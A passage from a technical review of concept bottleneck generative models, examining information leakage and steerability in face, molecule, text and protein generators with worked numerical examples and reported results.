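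A user requests a concept by giving its term a weight of 1 and negates it with a weight of −0.001. This negative weight is so close to zero that negation mostly removes the concept's term and pushes only slightly in the opposite direction.

Kim and colleagues' formulas do not guarantee their claim that all information passes through explicit concepts. The network computes each concept's logits from all of v. It converts them into probabilities for the concept loss and into an energy, which is the log of the sum of their exponentials. Suppose one state gives "smiling" and "not smiling" logits of 2 and 0, and another gives 7 and 5. The probability of a smile is 0.88 in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the logits, but the energies are about 2.1 and 7.1. Adding the same amount to both logits changes the energy in a way the concept labels do not constrain, so the smile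 term can also encode how likely a particular pose or hair colour is.

Training encourages this because the other part of the loss trains the summed energies to describe the full distribution of internal states, and eight labels are far too few for that. Removing the unlabelled channel may therefore move its contents into the concept terms. If the smile term also affects the hair, changing its weight could change both.

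The published tests do not settle whether this happens. Kim and colleagues generated 5,000 faces and checked how often a classifier's labels agreed with the intended concepts. Agreement was 75.7%, compared with 74.4% for the earlier concept bottleneck autoencoder, and image quality was almost the same, with an FID of 9.74 against 9.77. Their workshop poster reports the same agreement for faces but a better FID of 6.47, and adds results for birds, with 82.4% agreement against 75.6%. High agreement across all concepts does not show that steering works, because most of a face's concepts may match even when the one the user changed does not.

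The first version reports "no evidence of leakage from non-interpretable channels", based on looking at edited pictures. It does not measure the information in each concept's energy or count unwanted changes. A direct test would change the weight of a single concept, keep the starting noise fixed, and measure changes in properties outside the eight listed concepts, such as hair colour.

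## The variational hard concept bottleneck

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by removing the unlabelled channel. Martínez-García and colleagues instead change the form of the concept values. Their layer, the variational hard concept bottleneck (VHCB), passes each concept on as 0 or 1, which it derives from an estimated probability.

They object to earlier generators, which compute soft concepts from the internal state by a fixed rule. Their main objection is that soft concepts are prone to leakage, which makes the generator harder to steer. They also object that a user can change the concepts of an existing input but cannot start from a list of concepts.

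The first objection fits the results from classifiers, although neither Ismail and colleagues nor Kulkarni and colleagues had measured leakage in their generators.

The VHCB estimates probabilities for a set of binary latent variables, which are variables the model has to infer, such as whether the face it is about to generate will smile. It maps these estimates to hard concepts. A layer can get a hard value from a threshold or from a random draw. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the random draw for the classifiers of Havasi and colleagues.

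### Training with binary latent variables

Hard values are difficult to train with. Training adjusts each weight in a network according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. If such a change raises the probability of a smile from 0.83 to 0.84, the thresholded value is still 1, so the picture stays the same and the loss gives no signal about which way to move the weight.

Martínez-García, Villacrés and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Variational Inference in Discrete VAEs using Error Correcting Codes*, describe one way around this. Their autoencoder has no concept labels, so it illustrates the general technique and not the specific design of the VHCB. It works in three steps:

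1. The encoder takes a picture x and gives each bit m_j a probability q_j of being 1.
2. The program replaces each bit with a random number z_j between 0 and 1 that usually lies close to the bit's value.
3. The decoder makes the picture from these numbers.

The second step draws z from one of two mirror-image distributions, depending on the bit. If the bit is 0, the density of z is proportional to e^(−βz), which is highest at 0. If the bit is 1, it is proportional to e^(β(z−1)), which is highest at 1. β sets how closely z follows the bit. With β = 10 and a bit of 0, z averages 0.10 and exceeds 0.5 in only 0.7% of draws.

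In practice, the program draws a number ρ uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of drawing the bit, and a formula converts ρ and q_j into z_j. With β = 10 and ρ = 0.5, a probability of 0.83 gives z = 0.908, and a probability of 0.84 gives z = 0.910. Because z changes smoothly with the probability, training can compute how a small change in the encoder would affect the picture.

The decoder again receives continuous numbers, but this does not bring leakage back, because z does not depend on the picture once the bit has been chosen. For the same bit, the difference between a z of 0.908 and a z of 0.95 is noise, so each z carries at most one bit of information about the picture. In a soft concept layer, by contrast, the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 can depend on the lighting in the photograph.

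Another common method, Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise to a logit and squashes the result towards 0 or 1, with a setting called the temperature controlling how strongly. *Improved Variational Inference in Discrete VAEs using Error Correcting Codes* notes that training can become unstable because the method is very sensitive to this setting. In a concept layer, the method would also leave some room for leakage during training, because the squashed value still depends on the size of the logit. The added noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a decoder could usually tell a logit of 5 from a logit of 12, although both mean "smiling". If the model then passed on strict 0s and 1s after training, the decoder would lose information it had learned to rely on.

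A third method, the straight-through estimator, passes on a strict 0 or 1 but computes the training signal as if the value had not been rounded. This limits each slot to one bit during training but makes the training signal inaccurate.

### What the training objective charges for

The binary autoencoder maximises the same kind of objective as an ordinary VAE, a reconstruction term minus a KL term. For binary variables, the KL term is simple to calculate. If ν is the prior probability that a bit is 1, each bit costs

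q·ln(q/ν) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − ν))

With ν = 0.5, the penalty is zero for a probability of 0.5, 0.24 nats for 0.83, 0.64 for 0.99, and ln 2, or 0.69, for complete certainty. The penalty therefore grows with the information the model stores, and the model becomes confident about a bit only if that improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty.

This objective doesn't tie any bit to a particular concept, such as smiling. To turn such an autoencoder into a concept bottleneck, designers also need a loss that compares some of the bits with concept labels, like the concept loss of Ismail and colleagues. They also need an unlabelled channel, which matters more with hard concepts than with soft ones because soft concepts can carry some of the detail that the labels leave out.

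The decoder must also respond to the bits. Martínez-García, Villacrés and colleagues tested this by drawing random bits, generating a picture from them, and checking whether the encoder could recover the bits from the picture. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, a model with ten bits got 14.2% of the bits wrong, with at least one error in 62.2% of pictures.

The remedy comes from telecommunications, where engineers protect a message by adding redundancy. The model copies each bit several times before the decoder uses it. The encoder then estimates every copy separately and multiplies the estimates together. If two copies of a bit have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 of being 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for a 1 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for a 0. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a probability of 0.86 that the bit is 1.

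With ten copies of each bit, the share of wrong bits fell from 14.2% to 4.0%, and the share of pictures with any error fell from 62.2% to 32.1%. The model also fitted unseen pictures better, with the average log-likelihood rising from −245.0 to −230.8. More copies did not help further, as twenty gave 4.4% wrong bits and thirty gave 4.5%, and the fit was worse than with ten.

If the encoder can't recover a requested concept, such as a smile, from the generated picture, the request may have had no visible effect. But recovering the concept doesn't prove that people would see it. The encoder and decoder are trained together, so they could learn to transmit the concept through faint marks, as the networks that turned aerial photographs into maps did. A test of steering therefore needs an evaluator that was not trained with the generator.

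### Generating from a list of concepts

Martínez-García and colleagues credit their probabilistic formulation with allowing direct generation from a specified set of concepts. In a model with binary latent variables, this usually takes four steps:

1. The user fixes the requested concepts, for example "smiling" at 1 and "glasses" at 0.
2. The program draws the other concepts from their distribution.
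3. It draws the unlabelled variables from theirs.
4. The decoder makes a picture from the complete list.

Repeating the last three steps gives a series of different people who should all be smiling and have no glasses.

The generators in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* have a deterministic concept layer but start from random noise. A user can draw fresh noise, overwrite every concept, and get a new face each time without supplying a photograph. The objection that deterministic layers can't do this is therefore too strong if taken literally. Conditional generators such as CVAE and CGAN, which Ismail and colleagues used as baselines, also make new pictures from noise and a list of concepts.

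The deterministic layer has no way to choose the rest of the face to fit the request. It computes both the concepts and the unlabelled channel from the fresh noise, which already describes a complete face with its own expression. Overwriting the concepts leaves the channel unchanged.

Suppose half of all faces smile, and the unlabelled channel records whether the mouth is open. In the training photographs, the mouth is open in 80% of smiling faces and 20% of the others. Fresh noise then gives an open mouth half of the time, even when "smiling" is set to 1, so only 50% of the new smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 80% in the training photographs. If the channel instead holds an exact copy of the smile, the decoder receives contradictory values in half of the requests.

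Overwriting combines the requested concepts c with a channel value u drawn from p(u), its distribution across all faces. The value should instead be drawn from p(u | c), its distribution across faces that have the requested concepts. These distributions are the same only if the concepts and the channel are independent.

A deterministic model can also draw from the correct distribution if the user keeps drawing fresh noise until the concept layer shows that the face has all the requested concepts. This avoids conflicts because no concept is overwritten, provided that the layer's readings are correct. For eight independent concepts that are each true of half of all faces, this takes 256 draws on average, and the program has to generate only the last picture in full. For 40 such concepts, it takes about 1.1 trillion draws. Real concepts are neither balanced nor independent, so common combinations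 need fewer draws and rare ones need many more.

A distribution over concept values and the unlabelled channel removes the need for this search. It can also fill in concepts that the user did not mention, but only if it represents how concepts occur together. The 2024 autoencoder draws every bit independently. If a face generator did the same, with a probability of 5% for "bald" and 30% for "wavy hair", 1.5% of its samples would specify both. Avoiding this requires a distribution that represents dependence between concepts, such as the Gaussian in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* or the set of typical profiles in the latent class model. Such a distribution also gives a probability for the whole request, which could be used to warn users when a combination is very rare in the training data.

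### How a distribution can discourage a second copy

A distribution in the bottleneck can also affect what the model learns. Suppose the prior treats the concepts c and the unlabelled channel u as independent. The average KL term over the training pictures then splits into four parts:

I(x; c, u) + I(c; u) + KL(q(c) ‖ p(c)) + KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

The first part is the information the whole bottleneck holds about the picture. The second is the information the concepts and the channel share. The last two measure how far the overall distributions of c and u are from their priors.

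The second part penalises duplication. In the earlier example of a smile stored twice, the slot and its copy shared one bit. Under this KL term, the copy adds a penalty of 0.69 nats per picture and improves nothing, so training favours a model without the copy.

The VAE of Ismail and colleagues also has a KL term, but it applies to the latent vector before the concept layer. The layer can copy information about the smile into several embeddings without raising that term, because the latent vector holds the information only once.

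The penalty works less well if the slot is sometimes wrong. Suppose the slot has the wrong value for the smile in 5% of training pictures, and drawing the wrong expression adds 50 nats to the reconstruction loss. An accurate copy in the channel then reduces that loss by an average of about 2.5 nats per picture, well above the 0.69 nats it adds to the penalty. A label such as "smiling" also leaves out how broad the smile is, so the channel can legitimately carry information about the mouth.

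Even if the penalty removes all shared information, it protects direct generation better than it protects edits. Verghese and colleagues showed this kind of failure with a channel that records whether the smile and the hair colour match. If the user requests a smile and the program draws the channel at random, all of the faces smile, and half have light hair and half have dark hair, as desired. But removing the smile from one of these faces would change its hair colour. A generator that follows a list of concepts accurately may therefore still edit poorly, so the two abilities need separate tests.

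### Activating and deactivating concepts

Martínez-García and colleagues also propose a framework for testing steerability across several tasks, including adding (activating) and removing (deactivating) concepts. The earlier tests either only added concepts or averaged the results for adding and removing them.

The outcome of an edit has two sides. Target accuracy is the share of interventions that produce the requested concept value in the output. Non-target accuracy is the share of the other concepts that an intervention leaves unchanged. Balaji and colleagues, who use both measures, credit Martínez-García and colleagues with inspiring the second. For N edits of concept j in a model with k concepts, one can write them as

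target accuracy = (edits after which concept j has the requested value) / N

non-target accuracy = (other concepts with the same value before and after, added up over all edits) / (N × (k − 1))

A simple example shows why neither measure is enough alone, and why activation and deactivation need separate scores. Suppose the only concepts are "smiling" and "light hair", each is true of half of all faces, and they are independent. Four generators that respond to edits of "smiling" in different ways would score as follows:

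| Response to the edit | Target accuracy, activation | Target accuracy, deactivation | Non-target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the face unchanged | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Draws an unrelated face | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Makes every face smile | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the request but changes the hair colour of half the faces | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The second and third generators both average 50% target accuracy, although one ignores the original face and the other can only add smiles. The fourth is the generator from the earlier example, whose smile score also records hair colour.

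Rare concepts complicate the comparison. If a concept is true of 5% of faces, a generator that draws an unrelated face each time scores 5% for activating it and 95% for deactivating it. The concept would also count as unchanged in 90.5% of edits to other concepts, because two random faces usually both lack it. Depending on how common the concepts are, a non-target accuracy of 90% can therefore come from careful editing or from drawing unrelated faces.

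A high average can also hide frequent side effects. If each of seven other concepts stays the same in 95% of edits, and the changes are independent, only 70% of edits leave all seven unchanged. With 39 other concepts, the figure falls to 13.5%.

A more serious limit for studying leakage is that non-target accuracy covers only concepts on the list. In the smile-score example, hair colour had no label. If the list had contained "glasses" instead, the fourth generator could have scored 100% on everything while changing half of the hair colours. Researchers could detect more of these changes by building the layer from a few of CelebA's 40 attributes and checking the rest with separate classifiers.

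Some changes in non-target concepts are reasonable. A broad smile raises the cheeks, so a natural edit of "smiling" may also change "high cheekbones". Non-target accuracy counts this change as an error, so a generator that scores 100% may produce unnatural smiles.

Direct generation does not start from an original face, so there is nothing to preserve. The natural measures are how many of the requested concepts appear and how varied the faces are. Variety matters because a generator that had memorised one suitable face for each request would match every concept perfectly.

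Martínez-García and colleagues report that, under their framework, the VHCB "consistently improves steerability". This is evidence that the new layer steers better than the designs it replaces. It is weaker evidence about leakage, because steerability can rise for other reasons. For example, the decoder may have been trained more on values of exactly 0 and 1, which are the values a user sets during an edit. A consistent gain can also be small or come with worse images, either of which would limit its practical value.

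### Separating hardness from randomness

The smile score that also records hair colour, with its four values of 0.01, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99, can help to separate the effects of the VHCB's two changes, hard concepts and a probabilistic layer. Four versions of the layer would pass on the following amounts of information about hair colour, beyond what the smile label contains:

| | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
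|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 bit (the score itself) | 0.16 bits (the score plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.09) |
| Hard | 0 bits (threshold at 0.5) | 0.03 bits (a random draw with the score as its probability) |

Either change alone removes most of the leak. The hard versions leak least, although sampling restores a little of the leak because a dark-haired smiling person gets a 0 in one draw out of ten, while a light-haired smiling person gets a 0 in one out of a hundred. The figures assume the scores stay the same. A generator trained with Gaussian noise could learn to move its scores further apart, which might shrink the advantage of adding noise to a soft score.

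Sampling also makes the slot less reliable. In this example, the random draw gives the wrong smile value for 5.5% of faces, while the threshold always gives the right one. As the calculation with the second copy showed, errors of this size can make it useful for the model to store the smile in the unlabelled channel too. Sampling would then reduce steerability, even in a layer that hardly leaks.

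On the clothing pictures, with ten bits and ten copies of each, drawing the bits at random from the encoder's probabilities gave 4.0% wrong bits, while taking the more likely value of each bit gave 0.5%. Without the copies, the error rates were almost the same, at 14.2% for random draws and 14.4% for the more likely values. A model could therefore train with random draws and take the more likely values when a user wants to read or edit a picture, although its decoder would still have learned from the less reliable values.

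Training all four versions with the same generator and the same unlabelled channel would isolate the cause of the VHCB's improvement. If the hard version with a threshold steered as well as the probabilistic one, hardness would explain the better edits, and the distribution would mainly add direct generation.

A recent test on classifiers resembles part of this comparison. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes retraining several models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with shuffled concept labels, so that the concept slots lost their proper meaning. A model that predicts only from the meaning of its concepts should then have chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

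The plain hard model, which treats concepts as independent, stayed at or near chance. So did the latent class model, which is also hard but represents how concepts occur together. The stochastic model, which represents this with a Gaussian, reached 5.0% on CIFAR-100. A label-free concept bottleneck model, which passes on continuous scores, was almost as accurate as it had been with the correct labels. In a second test, the researchers trained the models on the correct labels and then revealed the true value of every concept. The three hard models became more accurate, while the continuous one became much less accurate.

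These results suggest that hardness is the main protection against leakage, since a richer distribution over the concepts did not reduce leakage below that of the plain hard model, and in the latent class model it did not increase leakage either. But the shuffled labels make the first test easy for hard models. When a label is unrelated to the picture, the best prediction is the same for every picture, so a hard slot transmits almost no information. A face generator trains on labels that it can learn, and its reconstruction loss rewards it for using spare capacity in the bits.

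## A test on molecules

Steering scores for faces depend on the judgment of a classifier or a person, either of which can be wrong. For a molecule, a program can check the atoms and bonds to determine exactly whether a feature such as a five-membered ring is present. Balaji and colleagues added a soft concept layer to a generator of small molecules and tested both concept activation and deactivation. They also measured non-target accuracy, a metric they credit to Martínez-García and colleagues. The concept layer performed worse than it had on faces, which they suspect is due to leakage.

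### The generator and its concepts

The training data come from QM9, a collection of small organic molecules. According to *Quantum chemistry structures and properties of 134 kilo molecules* (2014), QM9 contains all 133,885 species from the much larger GDB-17 database that have at most nine heavy atoms (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine).

The generator is a VAE that treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. For each pair of its nine atom slots, the decoder gives the probability of a bond. The program keeps every bond with a probability of at least 0.5, adds any others it needs to hold the molecule together, and picks the most likely type for each atom and bond.

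The concept layer is a small network between the latent vector and the decoder. It turns the latent vector into soft concept values and is trained jointly with the rest of the generator. Balaji and colleagues do not describe an unlabelled channel. They compared this bottleneck model with a conditional model, whose encoder and decoder receive the concept labels as extra input, and with the concept controller, which searches for a small change to a frozen generator's latent vector.

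The concepts are MACCS keys, a standard list of numbered substructures. RDKit's *MACCS.txt* defines nearly all of them as patterns of atoms and bonds. For example, key 96 is a five-membered ring, and key 151 is a nitrogen atom with a hydrogen attached. According to the file, other programs sometimes give different results, mostly for aromatic rings. This hardly matters here, because the same software can label the training molecules and check the edited ones.

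Balaji and colleagues built four concept sets, two with 10 keys and two with 35. For each size, one set contains balanced keys, and the other contains keys chosen to be both balanced and uncorrelated.

Adding the layer did not harm ordinary generation much. Between 69% and 74% of samples were chemically valid, compared with 74% without the layer. The Fréchet ChemNet distance, a molecular counterpart of the FID, improved from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14.

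### Editing one concept

For each concept, the researchers found 1,000 latent vectors whose molecules lacked it and 1,000 whose molecules had it, then switched the concept on or off. An edit that produced an invalid molecule counted as a failure. The results for activation were:

| Concept set | Target: bottleneck | Target: conditional | Target: controller | Non-target: bottleneck | Non-target: conditional | Non-target: controller |
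|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 balanced | 31.98% | 16.12% | 18.84% | 54.77% | 78.24% | 66.68% |
| 10 uncorrelated | 32.49% | 25.12% | 20.03% | 62.88% | 75.30% | 67.69% |
| 35 balanced | 17.83% | 15.40% | 19.03% | 71.36% | 79.20% | 67.84% |
| 35 uncorrelated | 13.52% | 15.06% | 13.30% | 72.73% | 78.99% | 70.72% |

With ten balanced concepts, the bottleneck model produced the requested substructure twice as often as the conditional model, but it also changed nearly half of the other concepts. Its scores are close to what a model would get by replacing the original with an unrelated molecule in every edit. If each substructure occurs in 40% of molecules and 79% of the edited molecules are valid, unrelated molecules would score about 32% for activation, 47% for deactivation and 52% for non-target accuracy. The bottleneck model scored 32% for activation and 47% for deactivation, with non-target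 accuracy of 55% and 52% respectively. The higher target accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of better control, although the match doesn't prove that the edits produced unrelated molecules.

With 35 uncorrelated concepts, the bottleneck's advantage disappears. The gap of 1.5 percentage points in activation may be noise, since the controller's activation scores had standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.9 points over four runs. But the conditional model was clearly ahead on deactivation, 44.6% to 32.0%.

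The controller's results show that target accuracy depends on how much change a method allows. Lowering the limit on its search from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced activation on the ten balanced concepts from 18.8% to 13.3% and raised non-target accuracy from 66.7% to 77.7%. With the limit at 0.2, the controller was close to the conditional model on both measures.

### Requests that no molecule can meet

Some of these edits were impossible. The 35 balanced concepts include both "contains nitrogen" (key 161) and "nitrogen with a hydrogen attached" (key 151). If a molecule has no nitrogen and the user switches on only key 151, the concept list describes a molecule that cannot exist. Switching off only key 161 in a molecule that has nitrogen creates a similar contradiction, because the keys for nitrogen's bonds stay on.

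Choosing uncorrelated concepts did not remove such conflicts. That set of 35 has a key for a carbon-carbon double bond and another for the same bond with further atoms attached, so the second requires the first. It also has keys for a ring of eight or more atoms and for at least three methyl groups. A molecule with both would need at least 11 heavy atoms, because each methyl group needs a carbon outside the ring, but the generator has only nine slots.

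Balaji and colleagues therefore ran a second test, the minimum Hamming distance edit. The Hamming distance between two concept lists is the number of positions at which they differ. The program finds the concept lists in the training data that have the requested value and steers towards the one closest to the current list.

The concepts "nitrogen", "nitrogen with hydrogen" and "single bond between carbon and nitrogen", listed in that order, show how this works. A molecule without nitrogen has the list (0, 0, 0), and editing only the second concept gives (0, 1, 0), which is impossible. The nearest possible list that keeps the edit is (1, 1, 0), which fits a molecule whose nitrogen carries a hydrogen and has a double bond to carbon. Turning on the second concept therefore also turns on the first.

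QM9 suits this test unusually well. A set of photographs lacks many faces that could exist, but *An Imbalance in the Force* explains that the databases behind QM9 list all compounds that satisfy simple rules of chemical feasibility. A combination missing from QM9 is therefore probably impossible under those rules for a molecule of this size. A rare combination may still be possible but missing from the training data, because the researchers set aside about 33,000 molecules for validation and testing.

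The change made little difference with ten concepts but a large difference with 35. The bottleneck model's activation rate rose from 17.8% to 31.5% on the balanced set and from 13.5% to 25.1% on the uncorrelated set. The conditional model's rate also rose but ended lower, going from 15.4% to 24.7% on the balanced set and from 15.1% to 18.9% on the uncorrelated set. Since the conditional model improved and has no concept layer, at least some of the failures in the single edits probably came from the requests themselves.

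At the same time, non-target accuracy on the 35 balanced concepts fell from 71.4% to 49.3% for the bottleneck model and from 79.2% to 66.4% for the conditional model. Part of the drop is deliberate, since these edits include changes to other concepts, but the bottleneck model lost more. By contrast, the controller left at least 85% of the other concepts unchanged, but its activation rate fell below 10% on every set, perhaps because its search now had to match more of the list within the same limit.

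Balaji and colleagues present the second test as a way to separate a faulty bottleneck from an impossible request, but it does so only partly, because the new edit also overwrites more slots. If the slot for "nitrogen" holds a copy of the information about "nitrogen with hydrogen", a single edit leaves that copy in place to counteract the request, while the larger edit may replace it. The improvement could therefore also come from removing leaked information. Verghese and colleagues saw a related problem in classifiers, where correcting only some concepts could do harm that correcting all of them did not. Sorting the single edits by whether the resulting list occurs in QM9 would help distinguish the two causes. If edits that produce lists found in QM9 failed as often as the others, the model would be at fault.

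### Whether leakage explains the weak results

Balaji and colleagues call leakage a plausible explanation and attribute it to the simple network that computes the concepts. They did not measure leakage, but their sample counts show that the model with ten concepts has some. Ten binary values allow 1,024 combinations, so a model with hard concepts, no unlabelled channel and a deterministic decoder could make at most 1,024 different molecules. Of the 10,000 samples from the model with ten balanced concepts, 69.9% were valid and 83.0% of those were distinct, or about 5,800 molecules. If the concept values are the decoder's only input, their exact sizes must carry information that the labels leave out.

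This information may not spoil the edits. Models usually leak more when they have fewer concepts, as Parisini and colleagues found in classifiers, but single edits worked about twice as often with 10 concepts as with 35.

A simpler explanation is that the layer predicts its concepts poorly. Balaji and colleagues compared its predictions with the substructures in the molecules it went on to generate, and the two agreed only 62% to 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for a balanced concept. A slot that is right 63.5% of the time, with both kinds of error equally common, provides about 0.05 bits about its concept out of a possible 1 bit. With 35 balanced concepts, about 13 slots are wrong for an average molecule. The 71% for the uncorrelated set may also overstate how well the layer predicts concepts, because a ring of eight or more atoms must be rare among such small molecules, so "absent"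 is nearly always right.

These errors and the invalid molecules could account for most of the failed edits. If edited slots agreed with the output as often as ordinary slots do, and edited molecules were valid as often as ordinary samples, the success rate would be roughly concept accuracy times validity. The table compares this estimate with the bottleneck model's average target accuracy over activation and deactivation.

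| Concept set | Concept accuracy | Valid samples | Estimated success | Single edits | Nearest-combination edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 balanced | 63.5% | 69.9% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| 10 uncorrelated | 65.6% | 74.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% | 45.5% |
| 35 balanced | 62.3% | 70.3% | 43.8% | 22.5% | 40.4% |
| 35 uncorrelated | 71.1% | 68.5% | 48.7% | 22.8% | 40.4% |

The estimate is crude because the edits start from selected molecules and a slot can agree with the output without causing it. Still, only the single edits on the large sets fall far below the estimate, and those edits are the most likely to be impossible.

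Leakage could be causing the low concept accuracy, if storing other details that the decoder needs makes the layer worse at predicting concepts. The controller offers a rough check because it is trained only to predict the concepts. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* gives this as the reason for the controller's higher accuracy on faces. On molecules, the controller was only 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points more accurate than the bottleneck model. Competition with reconstruction therefore seems to explain a small part of the errors, although the controller was reading a separately trained generator.

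The generator may be a larger part of the problem. A ring exists only if all its bonds do, so a decoder that got each bond right 95% of the time, independently, would complete a five-membered ring 77% of the time. The decoder also has to place atoms in numbered slots, and a small change to a molecule can renumber many of them. Balaji and colleagues name this fixed numbering as a weakness. Matching graphs regardless of numbering would avoid it, but the computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of atoms, so they plan to use a different generator.

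Poor concept learning and leakage can occur together, so they need separate measurements. When a predicted concept carries less information about the label than the true one, Parisini and colleagues treat this as poor concept learning and count it as zero leakage. A molecule generator would suit these measurements because the true concepts are exact. An easier test would be to round the layer's values to 0 or 1 before decoding and check whether edits work more often.

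### The plan to use concept embeddings

Balaji and colleagues intend to replace their simple layer with concept embeddings, which they expect to respond better to interventions. This is an odd remedy for leakage. *Learning to Receive Help* compared embeddings with ordinary soft concepts in classifiers and found higher leakage scores for embeddings on all five tasks. For example, the scores were 28.3% against 13.1% for adding handwritten digits and 42.5% against 21.0% for birds. Parisini and colleagues consider that score unreliable, but they also found leakage in embeddings using their own measures. No training setting they tried improved concept learning while reducing what each embedding revealed about other concepts.

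The plan makes more sense if the aim is responsiveness, since a model can leak and still respond well to interventions, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues. But the evidence for greater responsiveness in *Learning to Receive Help* is mixed. On birds with an incomplete concept list, the embedding model reached 91.5% accuracy after all available corrections, and the soft-concept model reached 76.7%. The embedding model already led by 77.8% to 60.9% after a quarter of the corrections, and the soft-concept model gained slightly more from the rest. On CelebA, however, the embedding model gained more.

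Molecule edits also differ from corrections in a way that may be a disadvantage for embeddings. If a molecule has no ring, the matching embedding is the one for "ring absent". Practice interventions with true labels always select the matching embedding, and Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets it became more informative about the label than the other one. They call this alignment leakage. A user who asks to add a ring to that molecule selects the embedding that does not match, which these practice interventions never select.

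## Concept bottlenecks in text and protein models

A list of topics cannot determine the next word of a sentence, so a language model with a concept bottleneck needs an unlabelled channel, just as a face generator does. Two recent text models and a protein model keep soft concepts and rely on their training methods to make edits work.

### Removing concepts from the unlabelled neurons

A language model usually writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to a pretrained model, Llama3-8B, just before the output. The pretrained model turns the text so far into an internal state. One small layer computes a value for each concept neuron from that state, and a parallel layer does the same for the unlabelled neurons. A single linear layer then uses both sets of values to score every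 token in the vocabulary.

All the parts learn together, from a concept loss, a loss for predicting the next token, and a penalty that keeps most of the weights from concept neurons to tokens at zero. The linear layer could still get the concept from the unlabelled neurons and ignore the concept neurons. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add a contest, known as adversarial training. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled neurons alone, while the unlabelled layer learns to produce outputs that make the classifier give every concept the same probability. The unlabelled layer's part of the loss is

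Σ_k p_k·log p_k

where p_k is the classifier's probability for concept k. The sum is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. The classifier has no role after training.

The researchers trained the model with and without this contest on four collections of text, using each collection's own categories as the concepts. To steer the model, they gave it no prompt, set the neuron for the requested concept to 100 and the other concept neurons to 0, and generated 100 tokens. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the requested category.

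| Text collection | Categories | Chance | Steerability without contest | Steerability with contest | Concept accuracy without | Concept accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| AGnews (news) | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

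Sun and colleagues describe steerability without adversarial training as close to random. This description fits the film reviews best. On the news and encyclopedia entries, the model did two to three times as well as chance, so it responded to some edits.

This is more direct evidence than the image experiments gave that the unlabelled channel can make an edit fail. The concept neurons recognised the categories equally well with and without the contest, so poor concept learning can't explain the difference in steerability. The contest acts on the unlabelled neurons, and steerability was 25 to 55 percentage points higher with it. By comparison, removing CB-GAN's orthogonality loss lowered steerability by 5.7 points. The contest could also have changed the model in other ways. A new classifier trained on the unlabelled neurons of each finished version would show how much concept information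 they contain.

Without the contest, many edits failed even though the model started with no text that could contradict the request. The contradiction probably builds up as the model writes. The model processes its own text again after each token, so if the first few words sound negative, the unlabelled neurons can encode this and make further negative words more likely, whatever the value of "positive".

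Because the last layer is linear, setting a neuron to 100 adds 100 times its weight for each token to that token's score. If that barely changes the category of the text, the weights must be tiny or must favour words that don't express the concept. The penalty on weights may contribute to this, because it applies only to the concept neurons. In the earlier example of a smile stored twice, a penalty on the slot's weight alone would favour a weight of 0 for the slot and 4 for the copy, so editing the slot would have no effect.

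The contest can miss leaked sentiment because its classifier is linear. If an unlabelled neuron stored the sentiment in the nonlinear code from the smile example (±2 at random for positive reviews, ±1 for negative ones), the classifier would give both sentiments equal probability, and the contest would not remove the code. The output layer is also linear, but it assigns probabilities to many words instead of two sentiments. It could therefore recover the sentiment by making "great" the most likely word at +2, "superb" at −2 and "poor" at ±1.

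The contest also does not limit extra information in the concept neurons, which still learn from the token loss. The steering test checks only the category, so it would probably miss the resulting side effects. For example, a request for a positive film review might also change the kind of film.

The text mostly stayed fluent. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower values mean more natural text, and Sun and colleagues take values around 500 as a sign of broken sentences. The contest raised perplexity from 59 to 116 on the film reviews and by less than 3 on the other collections. They also built a chatbot with separate neurons for detecting harmful requests and for controlling whether the reply is harmful. It followed 91% of interventions, this time with a user's request in the context.

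### True concept values in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn to fill in missing letters from the rest. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) added a concept layer to such models, with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. The 718 concepts include the organism a protein comes from, its function, and 14 properties that a program can calculate from the sequence, such as aromaticity, the share of its amino acids that are F, W or Y.

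During training, the model processes proteins with 25% of their amino acids hidden. A small network predicts a value ĉ_i for each concept, and the layer represents the concept as ĉ_i·e_i, where the embedding e_i is the same for every protein. This prevents one kind of leakage that was possible in the earlier image generators, because a fixed embedding can't store information about a particular protein. Another network produces an unlabelled embedding for each position in the chain, with an orthogonality loss to separate it from the concepts. A linear layer predicts the hidden amino acids from the concept representations and the unlabelled embeddings.

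The model uses independent training, so the linear layer receives the true concept values instead of the predictions ĉ_i. Ismail and colleagues conclude from this that "leakage is not possible".

The argument is partly right for the concept slots. Independent training keeps the linear layer from learning to decode information hidden in the concept predictions, because the layer never receives those predictions during training. But the predictions can still contain such information, as they did in the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues.

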